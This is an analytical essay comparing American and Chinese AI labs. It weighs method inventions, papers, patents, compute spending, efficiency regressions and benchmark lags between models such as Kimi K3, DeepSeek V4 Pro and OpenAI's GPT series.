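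A company's home country can also differ from the place where the work happened. DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American owner, and Barnett lists Chinchilla under both Britain and the United States. Baidu is a Chinese company, but it did its part of the work on mixed-precision training at its laboratory in California. OpenAI's GPT-2 team cited a 2016 image-recognition paper for pre-normalization. That paper is American if classified by employer, but its four authors were Chinese and worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Cottier and colleagues credited pre-normalization to Facebook. They considered the image-recognition version a separate invention because it belonged to a different kind of network.

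A single researcher can account for many of a company's methods. Noam Shazeer wrote or co-wrote the papers behind nine of Google's 14 methods on the 2023 list, including the Transformer, mixture of experts and SwiGLU. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Four of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, went on to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Anthropic has no methods on either list, although its founders helped write this influential paper.

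This matters for comparing countries because the United States has relied on researchers from abroad. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, although more still arrive than leave. The data don't show how many of them invented training methods. They also exclude people in China, so they can't show whether researchers who didn't move to the United States went to work for Chinese labs instead.

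### Models, papers and patents

Lists of methods are short and depend on a few people's judgement. Broader statistics cover thousands of papers or patents but measure invention less directly. Stanford HAI's AI Index counts notable models and highly cited papers, and Hung counts all AI publications. The most detailed patent comparison is a 2026 study by Hanming Fang and colleagues, which Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) summarises in *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More from America*. The AI Index chapter *Research and Development* (2026) adds data on how often later patents cite earlier ones.

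| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 59 | 35 | Stanford HAI |
| Papers among the 100 most cited from 2024 | 46 | 41 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI publications, 2025 | 12% | 36% | Hung |
| AI patents granted in 2023 | 48,197 | 183,302 | Stanford SCCEI |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 52% | 30% | Stanford HAI |

Of these measures, the United States leads on the three that count citations or include only papers and patents judged important, and China leads on the two that count every paper or patent equally. But the American lead in highly cited papers has shrunk quickly. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the 100 most cited papers and China had 33.

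Some sources give 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. Those figures come from the first edition of the AI Index chapter, which used a February 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database. The revised edition uses an April copy, which includes more models from 2025. Both editions count only the models that Epoch AI's staff consider notable. On the revised list, OpenAI had 20 models, Google 14 and Alibaba 11. DeepSeek had only four, but Barnett's list includes more than four of its methods, so a company's model count is a poor guide to how much it has invented.

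Estimates of countries' shares of AI publications vary even when they use the same database. Hung and Stanford HAI's AI Index both rely on OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, but for 2024 Hung gives China 33% of AI publications and the AI Index gives it 18%. Much of the gap comes from papers with no known country, which make up 39% of the AI Index's total. Leaving them out raises the AI Index's figure for China to about 29%. Different definitions of AI and ways of splitting credit for joint papers may explain the rest.

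The choice of field can reverse the order of the countries. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) covered only research on large language models and found the United States first and China second every year. Language model research is closer to training efficiency than AI research as a whole, which includes much work on cameras, robots and medical images.

Patents are the least informative evidence about language models. Fang and colleagues built their own classifier to find AI patents because the US patent office's classifier recognised fewer than four in ten. Companies with many AI patents may not have invented the methods that developers use. In Fang and colleagues' results for American companies, IBM ranks first or second in virtually every area of AI patenting, but it has no methods on either the 2023 list or Barnett's. In a patent count, Google's patent on the Transformer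 has the same weight as any other.

China's patents still have some value. Fang and colleagues found that in both China and the United States, a company's share price tends to rise more when the company receives an AI patent than when it receives another kind. Private Chinese firms also cite patents from state-owned companies and universities slightly more readily than they cite one another's, which suggests that publicly funded patents contain useful knowledge.

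Citations between the two countries are harder to interpret. According to Stanford SCCEI, Chinese AI inventors cite American patents far more intensively than American inventors cite Chinese ones. Stanford HAI reports the opposite, with Chinese patents appearing often in American filings and American patents much less often in Chinese ones. The two may be measuring different things. Stanford HAI's figures are shares of all citations, which depend on how many patents each country has and how many citations each patent contains. American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, so their patents tend to cite more. Fang and colleagues instead estimated how likely inventors in one country are to cite the other's patents, which is a better measure of who learns from whom. Their finding also fits the American lead in citations overall, but the disagreement is a reason not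 to rely on it heavily.

### Methods that companies keep secret

All these counts miss methods that companies never publish. Cottier and colleagues had to exclude GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which were among the most capable models of the time, because the companies had released too little information about them. Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 partly because their developers had described the training in detail, and acknowledges that the list misses any methods closed labs had developed for themselves.

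Companies have since become more secretive. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of some of their largest models. Companies produced 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 but only six in 2024, even though they now release more than 90% of notable models. These counts exclude papers written jointly with universities, so some of the drop could reflect more collaboration, but one would also expect a drop if companies were keeping their best results to themselves.

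Unpublished methods probably matter. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies consistently make small models more efficiently than others, which suggests that the more efficient companies have techniques of their own. The statistics can't identify those techniques or show whether several companies discovered the same method separately, which may well happen when they are all working on the same problems.

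Secrecy therefore shifts credit towards organisations that publish, such as Google, which published freely until about 2022, and Meta and DeepSeek, which released detailed reports with their models. OpenAI's more recent work and nearly all of Anthropic's are missing. Recent counts probably understate the American contribution, since the strongest American models are closed while many of the strongest Chinese ones come with published parameters and technical reports. Chinese companies have secrets too, and nobody outside the labs can say how large the correction should be.

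Secrecy also makes it harder to date inventions. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe for its reasoning model o1. In November 2024, two months after o1's release, the Tülu 3 team at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, published its recipe for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a report on its own reasoning model, R1, explaining how to train one at large scale. Credit therefore depends on whether it goes to the first working system, which was OpenAI's, or to the first public recipe, which came from the Allen Institute or DeepSeek, depending on how complete a recipe has to be.

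## Do the leading companies owe their position to better methods or to more compute?

Even if a company keeps its methods secret, better methods should show up as models that score higher than their training compute and release date would predict. Mertens and colleagues looked for such companies among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found large differences in efficiency between developers, but concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Anson Ho reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 by asking how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Compute probably explains more of the leaders' position than better methods do, but the statistics support this less firmly than they appear to, and a lab's ability to find new methods also depends on compute.

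### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected it for guessing, and fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Release dates are divided into three periods. The period term is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures whatever sets a company apart throughout the sample, and the model term captures what remains.

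In the fit, b is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises the left-hand side by 0.789. Dividing any other term by b converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

efficiency gain = 10^(term / b)

Microsoft's developer term is 1.407, which means its models are about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, the baseline group. The table converts the published terms for all ten main developers in the same way. The ranges reflect the published standard errors but not the uncertainty in b.

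| Developer | Gain over small developers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | 41× to 92× |
| Microsoft | 60× | 37× to 99× |
| 01.AI | 23× | 9× to 57× |
| xAI | 13× | 0.2× to 950× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 0.2× to 550× |
| Anthropic | 9× | 0.2× to 390× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | 2× to 22× |
| Google | 6× | 2× to 19× |
| Meta | 5× | 1× to 23× |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 0.6× to 8× |

The efficiency estimates are least certain for the companies that matter most to this question. The data can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI was more efficient than a small developer, let alone than one another. Microsoft and Nvidia have the highest estimates and were clearly more efficient than small developers, but this may be partly because of how Mertens and colleagues define efficiency. They count teacher models as part of a developer's own technology, so a company that trains a small model on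 a larger model's outputs looks efficient even though training the larger model also took compute.

Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample and 45% among the 122 models from the main developers. Differences between developers explain 14% to 18% in these two samples, and progress shared across developers explains less than 10%. Much of the variation, 47% in the whole sample and 36% among the main developers, is specific to individual models.

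This large remainder comes partly from the data. Most of the 809 models are variants made by further training one of 211 base models. A variant usually gets the same training compute as its base, so the difference between a good variant and a bad one shows up in the model term. But each company's own models also differ so much in efficiency that it is hard to speak of a company's level. Among the main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and period.

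Whitfill's objection applies here too, because developers decide how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. The developer terms correct for lasting differences between companies' methods, but not for changes in a company's methods over time.

### Is the frontier really 80% to 90% compute?

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, which raises the left-hand side of the equation by 2.5. In their data, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone should have raised the left-hand side by 2.9, more than the entire improvement. For the equation to balance, the model term has to fall by 1.3. About two-thirds of that fall comes from Llama 2 70B doing better than the equation predicts for a Meta model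 with its compute, and the rest comes from GPT-4.5 doing worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model with its compute.

One possible reason for GPT-4.5's shortfall is that it used much less compute than estimated. OpenAI hasn't published how much it used. For 16 models, most of them closed, the team relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 operations, or about 4 × 10²⁷.

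A cost formula used by Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, makes it possible to check that number:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those values, the estimated 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5 would have cost between $5 billion and $22 billion. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million on the training runs behind its released models, including GPT-4.5. Even if the chips had run at peak speed throughout and cost $1.50 an hour, that many operations would have cost $1.7 billion. The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is therefore probably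 at least ten times too high.

Lowering it tenfold cuts the growth in frontier compute from about 5,000× to about 500×. With b unchanged, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5, or 84% of the improvement.

However, b may also be too high for large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation only to the 61 largest models from the main developers, b fell to 0.467. The second column of figures repeats the frontier comparison using that fit.

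| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Fit to all 809 models | Fit to the 61 largest models |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Progress that all developers share | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| The individual models | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

On these figures, better methods contributed 1.5 and compute 1.7, close to an even split. Using the lower compute estimate as well would reduce compute's contribution to about 1.3. Neither correction is exact, because they interact: if the closed models used less compute than is assumed in the data, a new fit would probably give a higher b. Still, the 80% to 90% figure depends on which models are included in the fit and on a guess about GPT-4.5.

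Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, and compute remained the main driver at the frontier. But this check leaves out the large closed models whose lead needs explaining. They also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they couldn't count the compute those models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

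The frontier comparison also explains why the best model of 2025 was so much better than the best model of 2023, which is slightly different from explaining why one company leads another. Companies competing at the same time differ much less in compute than models released 19 months apart, so differences in their methods matter more. An efficiency gain of 4× would make little difference next to compute growth of 500×. But if one company has ten times its rival's compute and the rival's methods are four times as efficient, the gap in effective compute is only 2.5×.

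### Inventing with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In that essay, Ho considers three ways a lab at such a disadvantage could compete: inventing methods faster than the richer labs, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Any of these can close the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. If both adopt a method that triples their effective compute, the richer lab still has ten times as much.

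Ho thinks the richer labs are more likely to invent better methods, mainly because research takes so much compute. Researchers need to test whether an idea still works as models get larger. Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's research compute goes to final training runs, which produce the models it releases. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

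| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

OpenAI therefore had about 24 times as much as Zhipu to spend on finding out what works, and about 41 times as much as MiniMax. The true ratio for Zhipu is probably a little lower, because its figure covers only computing bought from outside suppliers and omits hardware Zhipu owns. These figures are also based on spending, and final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending because experiments leave chips idle more often.

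If nine-tenths of OpenAI's spending went on exploration, a company that already knew what that exploration found could have trained the same models for a tenth of the money. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore be able to skip some experiments and put more of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu doesn't. Even MiniMax is a doubtful case, because the share of its compute that went into final runs falls to about 12% when the training runs for its Hailuo video models are excluded. That figure is a lower bound, since the total still includes video research.

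Ho takes the Chinese companies' spending on experiments as a sign that companies still need experiments even when they copy. That is reasonable, but some of the experiments may be attempts to invent something new, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Large labs also get more from methods whose gains grow with scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 91% of efficiency gains at the 2025 compute frontier to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. With the Transformer, the same tenfold lead in compute gives a lab a larger lead in capability. The team extrapolates that a lab training LSTMs would need about 22 times its rival's compute to gain the advantage that a lab training Transformers gets from ten times. A small lab may also overlook such a method because it looks unimpressive in the experiments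 the lab has enough compute to run.

The richer labs probably have more talented researchers too. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much at the American labs after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. However, salaries are only a rough guide to ability, and DeepSeek has invented important methods while paying less.

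The historical record points the same way, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, but concedes that they may not have needed the compute to come up with the ideas. Some useful methods, such as Muon, came from people with much less compute, but the measured gains from those methods are smaller.

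### The case for scarcity

A shortage of compute can also push a lab towards better methods. DeepSeek's latent attention saves memory, and its GRPO method does reinforcement learning without training a second network to judge the first one's progress, a step the usual method requires. A richer lab might have bought more hardware instead.

Ho suggests that compute-poor labs may also take more risks. A training run that fails because of a radical design might cost a small lab $5 million, but the same failure could cost a frontier lab a hundred times more, so the frontier lab has reason to keep to methods it trusts. This argument is weaker if the small lab bet just as large a share of its budget. A frontier lab can also try the design in a small run first. Scarcity probably matters more for its effect on what researchers work on than for its effect on risk-taking, since researchers have little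 reason to spend months saving memory if their company has plenty.

Mertens and colleagues offer a little statistical support, finding that developers of larger models tended to have lower efficiency, but the relationship was imprecise and not statistically significant. Another explanation they suggest is that researchers can repeat experiments and refine their methods more easily on small models. A rich lab making small models would also have that advantage.

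Scarcity can change who leads only if the poorer lab keeps the benefit long enough to use it. DeepSeek published both of its methods, so its richer competitors could adopt them. A lab that publishes everything can gain a reputation and attract researchers, but it can't hold an efficiency lead for long over competitors who read its papers.

### How methods spread

Publication is the simplest way for a method to spread, but companies now publish less than they used to. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warned that frontier developers were becoming reluctant to publish, which would keep new methods mostly among them until the methods leaked or others discovered them independently. That has partly happened, although DeepSeek's detailed reports have made the field more open than the paper predicted.

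Researchers also talk to one another and change jobs. Some move from rich labs to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and companies with the most compute have long hired from universities that have very little.

Sometimes people can reproduce a result once they know it's possible. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had. His clearest example is AlphaFold 2, the system for predicting the shapes of proteins that DeepMind presented in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design, including its use of attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer. They didn't know the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it, because DeepMind didn't publish its paper until the day theirs came out.

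On the proteins from a 2020 prediction contest, RoseTTAFold, built by an academic team, scored about 80% for how closely its predicted shapes matched the real ones. AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%, so RoseTTAFold's shortfall from a perfect match was twice as large. By a rough estimate, RoseTTAFold probably used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, so its methods may not account for all of the shortfall. The example shows that a well-informed team can quickly reproduce most of a breakthrough.

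OpenAI's rivals followed its first reasoning models at a similar pace. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, using perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on Epoch AI's ECI at the end of March 2025, six and a half months after the first reasoning models came out. OpenAI retook the lead with o3 about two weeks later.

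| Reasoning model | Developer | Release date in the ECI data | ECI score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0) |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval overlaps with those of both o1 and o3, so its exact place in the order is uncertain. Release dates also give only a rough idea of how fast a method spread. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and its rivals may already have been working on the same idea. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

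These cases help explain why followers are often only months behind, but Ho doubts that copying can offset a tenfold difference in compute. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. If that took three months, the leader would have three more months to improve. Ho also cites a finding from other industries that a 10% increase in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor stand-in for training efficiency, as Ho accepts, so this finding is weak evidence of how much an AI lab gains from other labs' research.

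The delay limits what a lab can gain by copying alone. A lab could still overtake a leader by copying most of its methods and adding one good invention of its own. DeepMind briefly did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had Google's compute. Ho thinks training on a rival's outputs helps poorer labs more than inventing or copying does, though probably not enough to close a tenfold gap either.

### American products built on Chinese models

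Richer labs can copy poorer ones too, and an open-weight model gives them more to work with than a paper. Some American companies have put Chinese models into their products. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model went into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training.

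Composer 2 is hard to credit to one country. Moonshot pre-trained the base model, Kimi, and Cursor's additional training made it a better programming model. Without Kimi, Cursor could have started from another open-weight model, though perhaps a weaker one. Cursor's dependence on Moonshot may be smaller or larger than Moonshot's quarter of the compute suggests, depending on how good the alternatives were.

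Chinese models are also popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Ho warns that this is a little misleading, because most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. This kind of adoption shows that Chinese models are good value. The models mostly help American companies that can't afford to pre-train a large model themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have stronger models, so they can gain more from the methods in Chinese technical reports than from the models.

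### Google's return to the frontier

Google's experience in 2026 shows that a lot of compute is not enough to lead. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites Google's large computing resources and capital spending of about $205 billion, but also delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro and a wave of departures. Google recovered in September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an intelligence index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash series.

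Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend capability to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate until Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. Alphabet, Google's parent, had said in July that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4.

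Google didn't say how much each factor contributed, and "organisational investment" could include better data and methods. Argon also generates a lot of text to reach its score, averaging 62,000 output tokens per task against 27,000 for Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. That fits an explanation based on compute, but we can't tell which model uses more compute per task without knowing their sizes.

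A company's total compute can also be a poor measure of how much its researchers can use. Google sells computing to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* reported that Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian had called this a natural result of being a "platform company". Counting all of Google's chips as DeepMind's therefore makes DeepMind look less efficient than it is.

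In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts can both be true if AI has taken over work that Google would otherwise have needed many more engineers to do, but has not yet sped up progress. They are harder to reconcile if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI caused the jump. Either way, AI that does research needs chips, and Ho expects this to favour the labs with the most compute, because they can run more copies of the best models to look for better methods.

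## Are Chinese labs more efficient than American ones?

Chinese labs are probably more efficient. Based on published numbers, they get perhaps two or three times as much out of each unit of training compute as American labs, though the same numbers are also consistent with no advantage. The estimate depends on how far Chinese labs trail in capability and how much less compute they use. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by some months even if it were equally efficient, so Chinese labs are more efficient only if they trail by less than their compute gap alone would explain.

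### Measuring the gap in capability

Since 2023, American developers have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek-V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

These lags are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) contrasts them with a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Estimating that lag requires a forecast.

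Even the backward-looking lag has to be estimated, because a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. From early results, scaling01 calculated an ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, then 5.3 months old, and GPT-5.4 Pro, then 4.4 months old. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. The score was uncertain, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The ends of that interval are roughly the scores of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, on a list that Epoch AI published in May, so the lag could have been anywhere from three to seven months.

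scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, or 2.9 months by trend lines. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among Kimi's strengths, make up 58% of the index. scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general capability. The ECI relies less on hand-picked weights than the Artificial Analysis index does. Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath.

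There was no lag on at least one narrow skill, front-end coding, which is the programming of what users see on a web page. The day after the announcement, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the open-weight gap

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better still. When it became available to programmers on 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

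Artificial Analysis changes the tests in that index between versions, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the company's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because Moonshot had released nothing better. Counting to Kimi's October launch instead gives a lag of 52 days. Someone worried about misuse would count to the day the parameters became public, but the October date is better for comparing what the labs can do.

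Raschka's figures measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, which people often treat as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps overlap because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and the strongest American models are closed. But the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, nearly three months further behind than Kimi.

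The averages for the two gaps also cover different periods. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The seven-month average for China goes back to 2023 and includes times when the lag was much longer, so it probably overstates how far behind Chinese labs have been on the ECI in 2026.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Governments closely track the cyber capabilities of open-weight models because anyone can remove these models' safeguards. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (Zhipu), and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar lag for October,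 with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

A lag of a few months can produce a large gap in scores. In a joint British and American assessment of cyberattack ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). American models had improved so fast in the first half of 2026 that a model a few months behind could score less than half as high.

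In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds it comparable to an Anthropic model from June, about four months before Kimi's launch, and concludes that the gap has broadly held. The comparison may understate what Moonshot can do because, as Maier notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its parameters.

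### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. If Chinese labs do this more than American ones, those benchmarks will understate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The best evidence on this comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. According to DeepSeek's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the lag at eight months, using tests it had chosen before seeing any results.

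| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public, fixing software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (private, rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public, cybersecurity puzzles) | 32% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public, competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% |

DeepSeek's model came close to Claude on a well-known coding test but fell far behind on a private one. CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. Across all its tests, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public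 ones.

Some of this difference probably reflects real gaps in skill. DeepSeek's model also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public, perhaps because DeepSeek had put less effort into cybersecurity. American labs train for benchmarks too, so this distorts the lag only if one group does it more than the other. Still, the lag could plausibly be two to four months longer on private tests than on public ones.

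Companies can also choose which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long texts or cybersecurity. Even with this selection, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of them. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that if one corrects for the model's unusually good benchmark scores, it is about as good as one would expect from its size. Its preliminary ECI lies on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

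Another objection is that American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap might be widening for this reason, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). But a stronger unreleased model doesn't necessarily lengthen a backward-looking lag, which depends only on when the leader first reached the follower's level. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, so far above Kimi K3 that it didn't affect Kimi's lag. Unreleased models matter more for the forward-looking lag. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

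Secrecy does hide how long labs wait between finishing a model and releasing it. If American labs wait two months and Chinese labs wait one, release dates make the lag look a month shorter than it is. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for a difference of about a month.

Finally, a model can score higher by writing longer answers, which take more computing. scaling01 judges Kimi K3's reasoning less efficient than that of American models, but gives no figure. If that's right, Kimi K3 would be further behind in a test that allowed every model the same amount of computing per answer. CAISI's cost comparison is some evidence that DeepSeek doesn't have this problem. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability. But these figures depend on token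 prices, so they don't measure how much computing each answer took.

### The gap in compute

The compute gap can mean the difference in compute between two training runs or between two companies' total compute budgets. Epoch AI estimates training compute for some models and states how confident it is in each estimate.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Confidence | ECI |
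|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 144.9 |
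| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

Training GPT-5 took about 14 times as much compute as training Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's best model of summer 2025, but only about four times as much as Qwen3-Max, a larger Alibaba model that scored slightly lower. Grok 4 took about 100 times as much as Qwen3-235B. But in April 2026, Ho wrote for Epoch AI that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so it is a poor guide to how much compute the leading labs needed.

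The American estimates are the least reliable, because OpenAI and xAI haven't published these figures. The 2026 models are even harder to compare, since Epoch AI's list has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. Ho guessed that the overall gap hadn't changed much over time but might widen as American companies finished their largest data centres.

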